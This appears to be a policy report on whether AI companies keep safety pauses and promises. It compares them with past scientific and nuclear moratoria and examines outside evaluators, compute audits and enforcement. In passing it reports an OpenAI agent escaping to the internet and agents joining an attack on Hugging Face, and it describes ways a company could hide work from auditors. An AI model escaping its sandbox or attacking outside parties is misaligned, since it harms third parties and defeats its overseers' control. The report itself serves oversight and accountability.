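| Anthropic, November to January: higher standards | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research projects and product releases | Anthropic must be satisfied | Over 18,000 issues fixed, more than 100 further staff moved | None of the work; the prospectus also mentions the delay |

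The companies were most specific about security, where they could name a gap and close it. On alignment, they promised more evidence or better progress but never said publicly how much would be enough. Afterwards, they mostly reported effort, such as staff moved and issues fixed, which a company can increase without getting closer to its goal.

Outsiders investigated what had gone wrong, sometimes in great detail, but the public has seen no independent confirmation that a company had finished its repairs before it resumed. Only the September case had clear conditions set in advance, and its results came out three weeks after training had restarted, too late for anyone to object. Apart from the Brotli flaw, the public evidence would look much the same if the companies had done half the work. Anthropic can still do better in January if it publishes the standards it has set and lets an outsider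 report, before pretraining begins, whether it met them.

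## How well were earlier moratoria and safety promises kept?

Scientists and governments have stopped dangerous work before, long enough ago that the results are known. AI companies' safety promises are more recent, but we can already see how well several of them have been kept.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues to stop the experiments it considered most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The pause was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had procedures for containing them.

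The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", although nobody inspected the laboratories and many scientists protested. One likely reason is that the researchers depended on journals and public grants, so a forbidden experiment would have been of little use to them.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict guidelines, with tighter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued its own guidelines in 1976.

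Twenty years later, Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that the people who had seen no risk now appeared to be right. So the moratorium was probably a response to a false alarm. It did little harm, because it lasted only seven months and did not restrict most biology research.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

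Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can study how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding this research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Several accidents had happened at government laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax.

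The pause was meant to produce a policy for deciding which experiments were worth their risks. Compliance was fairly easy to check because the NIH funded the work and could stop funding it. Privately funded researchers were only asked to join. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said the pause first halted 21 projects and the agency later let 10 of them continue.

In December 2017, more than three years after the pause began, the government adopted a review process for the riskiest proposals and the NIH lifted the pause. The result was modest, since the review panel examined only a handful of projects in its first few years. Critics still dispute the NIH's 2016 decision that the pause did not cover a grant for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. The first pause did not settle how to handle dangerous research of this kind, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding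 for it.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The fallout alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide whether a suspicious tremor needed an inspection.

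President Eisenhower responded in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) by offering to suspend US nuclear testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviets tested. The United States would then renew the suspension each year only if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress. These were the reverse of exit conditions, because the United States could resume testing if they were not met.

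All three countries fitted in more tests before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union kept testing after that date. On 7 November, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) announced that this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviets then stopped too. Each side relied on its own instruments to detect the other's tests. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reports that the Western promise depended on the Soviets setting off no explosion that Western monitors could detect.

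The negotiators could not agree on inspections. American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the Geneva network would be less effective than the experts had thought, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Burr and Montford say this assessment turned out to be wrong, but by then it had strengthened the treaty's opponents. The United States wanted 20 on-site inspections a year, and in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

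The American figure came from the idea of inspecting a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If inspectors had chosen tremors at random, a country that held five secret underground tests would have had about a 67% chance of an inspection at at least one test site under the American plan, and about 14% under the Soviet one. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so both figures are probably too low. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had another reason to refuse. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

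The nuclear testing moratorium lasted longer than the promises behind it. The United States extended its suspension by two months. Eisenhower (1959) then declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the country was free to resume testing after 31 December, with advance notice. According to Time, the Soviet Union had said it would not test until another country did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Even so, the three original powers did not test for another year and a half, mainly because none wanted the blame for resuming first.

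On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Its government acknowledged the harm from fallout but put national security first, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). The United States followed within weeks, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. These included a 50-megaton Soviet bomb in October 1961, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). The Soviet Union tested that bomb within two months of resuming, so it had clearly kept preparing during the pause. American officials later discussed whether a treaty could forbid such preparations but could think of no wording that would, according to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. A pause in AI development could create a similar problem, called compute overhang, if developers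 kept acquiring chips and then scaled up quickly when it ended.

The Pentagon constantly pushed to resume nuclear tests, but Moore finds in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that neither soldiers nor atomic scientists in Britain lobbied hard for them.

The moratorium was meant to lead to a complete test ban. Instead, in August 1963 the three powers signed a more limited treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space and required no inspectors on anyone's territory. Burr and Montford count the treaty as a success for public health, but it also made underground testing routine.

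### Why two pauses led to rules and one collapsed

The geneticists could not respectably resume their work until they had rules, so those who most wanted to continue had a reason to finish writing them. The virologists had a similar incentive, because the NIH would not fund their work until there was a policy. But anyone who wanted to resume nuclear testing could wait for the talks to fail.

Biologists could also follow the rules without a rival's help, for example by working in a better-sealed laboratory. The nuclear powers needed each other's permission to inspect, and at least one of them had weaknesses to hide.

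AI differs from all three cases in ways that mostly make a slowdown harder. Asilomar brought together one profession, funded largely by governments, and the test moratorium needed only three states to take part. A slowdown in frontier AI has to cover several American companies and their Chinese competitors. AI companies could also lose customers and investors within months, whereas hardly anyone was selling products made with recombinant DNA in 1974.

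The largest difference may be how easily a violation can be detected. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive traces or shakes the ground. A company that breaks a promise to stop training leaves no comparable sign, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or serving customers. But only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, while far more laboratories could do the experiments that Berg's group wanted to stop.

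### OpenAI's fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the project 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute and never came close to providing the promised amount. OpenAI said it closed the team to integrate its work into the company's wider research, but that does not explain the reported shortfall.

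OpenAI's promise specified an amount and a period, but it was less exact than it looked. Read literally, it meant a fifth of the compute the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, this amount would be less than 1% of the total by July 2027. In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. That would be far more compute, but OpenAI would decide what counted as safety work. No outsider had the figures needed to check whether OpenAI kept either version.

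### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. The government created no mechanism to monitor whether they kept these commitments.

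In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%.

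These figures measure disclosure better than conduct. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it scored zero. The scoring was also generous where a promise was vague. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The scores cannot show whether the commitments led any company to do more than it otherwise would have.

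Differences between the promises are more informative. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches its scores for individual companies.) Some secrecy about security is reasonable, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and no company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and what evidence would show it had been met. They also suggest a public report after six months.

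### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which the company would consider risks intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

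By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Most signatories had therefore done the part of their commitments that had a deadline, although some of their documents were thin. xAI published only a draft in time for the summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

The promise not to build too dangerous a model is much harder to assess, because each company sets its own limit and decides whether it has reached it. Two of the signatories also went on to act in ways that fit poorly with the promise.

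### Rules that depend on rivals

The clause that Rodriguez cites dates from the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a competitor's careless release. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that relaxing its rules would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change and remain more careful than the competitor. If it keeps to these terms, the public will at least know when it uses the clause. But OpenAI makes all the judgements itself, and would have to make them while under pressure to keep up.

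Anthropic's change went further. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 revision still committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

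For two and a half years Anthropic kept parts of this policy and adjusted others. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short by October 2024. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days past a three-month deadline. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which includes classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Earlier that month it had narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

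Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons in the announcement. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with a weak case for asking others to act. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone, since RAND had called the highest of its security levels "currently not possible".

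Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before having to keep it in the case that mattered most.

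The first two reasons explain why the old policy did not persuade other companies or governments to act. They are weaker reasons for Anthropic to stop binding itself, because it could have kept treating doubtful cases as dangerous. The third is more serious, but a pledge to pause would have had an effect precisely when a developer could not build adequate safeguards.

The new policy still requires a delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model capable of dramatically speeding up research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic may well be in such a race when a dangerous model arrives, since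 the leading American companies are often only months apart. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not oblige it to pause.

Opinions differ on how bad the change was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open retreat now to a silent one later. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the old policy clearly read as unconditional. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, but people who joined or trusted the company because of the pledge could reasonably have expected it to hold even when it became inconvenient.

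Anthropic has replaced its old safeguards for future models with published safety goals that it describes as nonbinding and grades itself. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found as many ways round its weapons classifiers as all the outsiders paid to look for them through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal had a deadline and a clear comparison to make, but Anthropic judged the result itself.

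### Which promises were kept?

| Promise | Date | Number | Outside judge | Cost of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Until a conference | None needed | None, apart from peers | Loss of reputation, perhaps of grants | Kept |
| Gain-of-function pause | None | None needed | The funder | Loss of funding | Kept, with exemptions |
| Nuclear test pause | One year, then extended | No tests | Rivals' instruments | Rivals resume | Held for almost three years, then collapsed |
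| OpenAI's compute for alignment | Four years | 20% | None | None specified | Not kept, according to Fortune |
| White House commitments | None | None | None | None specified | Public evidence for about half |
| Seoul frameworks | February 2025 | One per company | None | Embarrassment | Published by 12 of 20 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | None | None for later levels | None | None specified | Withdrawn |
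| Anthropic's goal for finding weaknesses | January 2027 | Match the bug bounty | None | None specified | Met early, by its own account |

AI companies were best at keeping promises with near deadlines. Deadlines also make small failures visible, which is why Anthropic reported tests that were three days late. But the promises with deadlines were also comparatively easy to keep, since a company can publish a framework or improve its testing without falling behind its competitors. Companies may therefore have kept these promises more because they demanded little than because they had deadlines.

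OpenAI's promise of a specific percentage of its compute did not help its alignment team, because nobody outside the company could see how much the team received. A percentage is useful only if someone can check both the team's compute and the company's total. The nuclear powers' promise to pause testing was much easier to check, at least for large explosions, and they kept it for longer than their formal commitments required.

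Only the older cases had outside judges and real penalties. The NIH could withhold money, and a nuclear power that resumed testing could expect its rivals to resume too. That threat delayed the collapse of the test moratorium but did not prevent it once the Soviet government decided it needed to test. None of the AI promises in the table had a stated penalty or an outside judge with authority over the company, so their record cannot show how well either would work.

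Eight cases are far too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since the cases are well known and differ in almost every other way. They do show that a pause can happen without a pledge. Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays". Without a promise, however, Anthropic's competitors had no way to count on the delay beforehand.

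## How can outsiders check what a developer is doing?

Competitors can count on a promised slowdown only if someone outside the company can check it. Outsiders need to check whether the restricted activity has stopped, whether the company is doing the safety work it promised, and whether that work has succeeded. A company could stop training on the agreed day but do no safety work, or do months of safety work without making any model safer.

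| What to check | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The activity has stopped | Complete records of what every chip did and who used which model | An announcement, or the lack of a new product |
| Safety work is under way | Staff assignments, compute used, code and results | A total budget for "safety" |
| The work has succeeded | Attacks and tests by people who did not do the work | Numbers of staff moved or faults fixed |

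A developer cannot easily show that it has stopped an activity, because its records have to be complete. Accurate logs from a thousand machines do not rule out activity in a data centre that nobody logged. Safety work is easier to show because the developer can produce the results. Assessors have to test the models and defences to find out whether that work has succeeded, however good the records are.

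### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment both during and after training. Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Placing outside evaluators inside an AI company follows the model of banking supervision. Some supervisors work permanently inside the largest banks, where they can read internal documents and question staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic itself makes this comparison. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors, and their agency can order it to fix problems. Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential. Evaluators at an AI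 company can't give orders and can pressure the company mainly by publishing, so limits on publication matter much more for them.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it does not reveal the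 redacted content.

Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. At the lowest of three levels, they investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi sets out the terms, and the table compares some of them with Anthropic's.

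| Company and evaluator | Team or duration | What the evaluator examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people, meant to be ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, narrow redactions |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | One review so far under way | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
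| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only internally |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Embedded interpretability researchers | What goes on inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

METR is also working with OpenAI and will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

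### What METR could see at Anthropic

The most detailed example of what an outsider can learn is METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says in a statement published by ETV Bharat that this work began well before the embedded evaluator arrangement and is separate from it.

METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw results for unreleased models and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. For a review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions,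 and interviewed key employees.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the narrow redactions it later agreed to for embedded evaluators. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. The assessment states its highest-level conclusions freely but leaves out most of the evidence behind them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

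The missing material includes the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further, thezvi points out. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL. METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, Infobae reports. This is a serious limitation because researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence, and other experts who might have read the same data differently cannot see it.

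METR's access did, however, let it check the company's public claim that the gain from AI was still less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that METR used figures available to outsiders only in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it cited a survey on model use that was weak evidence given its sample size, questions and framing. Anthropic let METR publish these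 criticisms, which is good evidence that its redaction rights did not allow it to block unwelcome conclusions.

METR was studying the pace of research, so its report does not show whether Anthropic kept any promise to slow down. Similar data could help show whether a slowdown was working, because scores for unreleased models should eventually rise more slowly if it was. But that change might take months to appear, and outsiders could not tell from scores alone which restriction the company had kept or broken.

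### Does the access match the promise?

thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements are nothing like employee-level access. The assessments are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's messages on Slack, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

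Three recently fired OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, although Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access. The published terms support the researchers' main complaint, though people in a dispute with a former employer may describe it harshly. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still prefers these assessments to none, and they could be a first step towards broader ones.

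Anthropic withholds less, but its exclusions for legally privileged material and model architecture could still limit outside checks. If lawyers direct an incident investigation, much of what it finds may become privileged. An evaluator who cannot see a model's architecture may be unable to check some of Anthropic's safety assessments of new algorithms.

The companies have two main reasons for withholding information. Anthropic says some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute or training, is commercially sensitive. According to NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open during the talks. Responding to Amodei's second essay, thezvi accepts that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes real access expensive and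 annoying to provide.

Keeping information from rivals is a better reason to restrict publication than to restrict access. An evaluator who has promised secrecy can read a document without any rival learning what it says. Access does create some danger, since each additional person who can reach a company's code or weights is someone else a spy could bribe or hack. A company can reduce that danger by having evaluators work on its own machines, as METR does at Anthropic. Security is a weak reason to keep evaluators out of ordinary staff discussions.

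Even with full access, outsiders would still need enough people to use it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He says they would have as many documents to go through as an employee does, would also have to design their own tests, and would find problems only in the areas they had time to reach. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, however, calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week. Krell's objection is strongest if METR has to judge whether the whole company is safe, but six people could probably check whether it follows one clearly written rule.

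### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. Companies give it access and free tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. During the study at Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data.

Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet these criteria and still need the company's goodwill, because it cannot study what happens inside AI laboratories if they refuse it access.

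A pilot in early 2026 shows how that dependence can affect what an evaluator publishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says METR staff tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. A reader commenting on the report cites a footnote and says that the companies could silently leave the process at any time, and that METR set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions and avoided unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

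Some other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still do excellent research, but its findings would be weaker evidence that OpenAI had kept a promise.

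Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, so a company that dislikes one year's findings could pick someone friendlier the next. Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the evaluators. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and such a law could also stop companies from ending the arrangement. Until then, an evaluator could announce in advance when it will publish each statement. If a company ended the evaluator's access, outsiders would at least notice the missing statement.

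### Verified compute disclosures

Evaluators in an office cannot watch every chip. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. The same records would also support rules that don't limit compute directly, because a company could otherwise follow a rule on most of its chips and ignore it on the rest. The process would work roughly as follows:

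1. The company logs every job on its chips and the hours each one used. Depending on the type of job, the entry also includes the user, the model, the data, a transcript, and whether the results feed into training.
2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
3. Staff and AI classifiers decide whether each job contributed to capabilities, including as a by-product of safety work.
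4. The company estimates how much compute was idle because chips were spare, broken or newly installed.
5. It publishes the share that went to each use, and the auditor checks the result.

The auditor first has to check that the company's log of computing jobs is complete. Suppose the company has 100,000 identical chips. In a 30-day month they provide 72 million chip-hours, so the logged jobs and idle time must add up to that figure. The auditor can check the number of chips against purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills. The obvious way to cheat would be to rent more chips through another firm and not report them.

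Next, the auditor examines a sample of jobs. It should draw the sample by chip-hour, so that larger jobs are more likely to be picked. Suppose the company runs 10,000 jobs that it calls safety research, and one of them is really a capabilities experiment that uses 5% of their total chip-hours. If the auditor picks 60 jobs and gives each an equal chance, it has a 0.6% chance of picking the experiment. If it draws 60 chip-hours at random and examines the jobs they belong to, the chance is 95%. If the experiment used only 1% of the chip-hours, the auditor would need about 300 draws to have the same chance.

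These figures assume that the auditor recognises mislabelled work when it sees it, which may be the hardest part. For example, a company could run thousands of safety tests and then use the transcripts as training data. Asking researchers what a job was for would not settle such a case. The auditor would do better to trace where the results went, and to count a job as capabilities R&D if its code or data helped build a more capable model.

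A company could also hide work by reporting it under other categories. In Larsen and Dean's example budget, before any cap, more compute sits idle than goes to safety research, so a false figure for idle time could conceal a lot of work. Electricity records would help detect this, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

Lifland and colleagues' rule that companies publish nearly all their safety work would make mislabelling less attractive. It would also let outside researchers judge whether the published results justified the compute the company said it had used. But a company might publish a weak version of a method and keep the better one secret, so the auditor would have to rerun some of the code and compare the results. Some safety findings, such as ways to get around weapons classifiers, should go only to a confidential reviewer.

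Anthropic is concerned about revealing how much compute it has, but it could publish the share used for capabilities R&D without publishing the number of chips, as long as the auditor knew both. Even perfect figures would show only how the company used its compute, not whether its safety research had succeeded.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees who run a job know its purpose, which a log may not show. They may also know about work outside the logs, or about a manager who told a team to call its project safety research. Suppose each person who knows about a breach independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, there is a 92% chance that at least one will report it. If only five know, the chance is 23%. Large breaches are therefore harder to hide, unless the company frightens all its staff out of reporting.

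thezvi worries about that kind of fear at OpenAI. The three researchers lost their jobs ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the company was right to fire them, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an assessor.

On 14 October, METR proposed that AI developers allow private staff interviews. The rules for using what staff say also matter, as Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep rumours out of the reports, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

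A useful whistleblower channel would let staff speak to an evaluator without a manager's knowledge, protect them from dismissal for doing so, and give the evaluator access to the records needed to check their claims. Checking the records also protects the company, because an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

Incident reports are most useful for checking whether safety work has succeeded. An OpenAI agent's escape to the internet in September showed that the August repairs had not been enough. A period without reports is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed or that the company kept quiet. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had disclosed it. If an agent escapes its sandbox but attacks no one outside the company, there is no victim to report it.

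An evaluator needs to read the company's internal incident log, including near misses. Each entry should say which model was involved, which defence failed and how long staff took to respond. Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, since the one with the most reports may have the best monitoring.

### Which records would prove that a 14-day wait was kept?

Anthropic's experimental waiting period is a good test for these methods because the rule is short and lasts only two weeks. An evaluator would need several records:

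| Record | What it would show | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and digital fingerprint of every saved version of the model | When the wait began and which model it covered | Use a nearly finished version before the wait begins |
| Every occasion on which a computer loaded the model's weights | Where the model ran | Run a copy on unlogged chips |
| Every internal use, with the user, purpose and transcript | Whether staff or AI agents used the model for capabilities R&D | Call the work safety research |
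| Origin of new code, experiment plans and training data | Whether the new model's output went into building its successor | Save the ideas and use them on day 15 |
| Private interviews and staff reports | Informal use that the logs missed | Tell very few people |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if the file does. If the company gives the evaluator the fingerprint of each model version as soon as it saves that version, it cannot later substitute another model or change the date.

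When researchers must wait before using a new model, the rule for when the wait starts is the easiest part to exploit. Reinforcement learning can go on for weeks and produce many useful versions of the model. If the wait begins only when training ends, researchers could use a version saved the day before. A better rule would forbid them to use any version less than 14 days old, including those saved during training.

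To check the exemption for safety work, the evaluator could sample the exempt jobs by chip-hour, as in a compute audit. It should also compare the logs with the total compute available, because a job on a hidden cluster would never appear in the sample.

METR's six evaluators could probably do this with the access Anthropic has described, since they don't need to know the model's architecture for any of these records. They could then publish the dates, the versions covered, the number of exempt jobs, the sample size and any breaches. Hardly any of that would help a competitor, so Anthropic would have much less reason to redact it than to redact the evidence on why its research was speeding up.

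Such a statement would be strong evidence that Anthropic had waited the full 14 days. To judge whether the wait was useful, the evaluator would also need to know which safety tests staff ran during that time, what they found, and what the company changed as a result. If the model went to capabilities researchers on day 15 regardless of the results, Anthropic would have followed its rule and delayed its research without making the model any safer.

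## What happens if a developer breaks its promise?

An evaluator who finds that a company has broken its promise can say so publicly but cannot punish the company. Whether anyone else can do so depends on where the company made the promise and what it said afterwards.

Alder is an invented AI company in California with listed shares, customers in Europe and as much revenue as Anthropic. On 1 March 2027 it announces on its website that it has stopped pretraining and will resume only after meeting two security goals. It must move all its model weights into restricted computing clusters, and the weights must then withstand a month of attempts by hired attackers to steal them. Alder moves the weights, but the attackers get in. On 15 April it resumes pretraining anyway and tells nobody. Repairs and another month of attacks would have taken until mid-June, so it has resumed two months early. An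 embedded evaluator notices a week later.

### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering Alder's promise. Its main provisions require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and to comply with it. The act does not require anyone to promise a pause.

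Alder made its promise on its website, not in its framework, so resuming early does not by itself violate the framework. Companies can easily keep such promises separate from their frameworks, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy and its SB 53 framework.

Even a promise inside the framework would not bind Alder for long. The act lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Alder could delete the promise on 14 April, resume training the next day and wait until mid-May to publish the change and its reasons.

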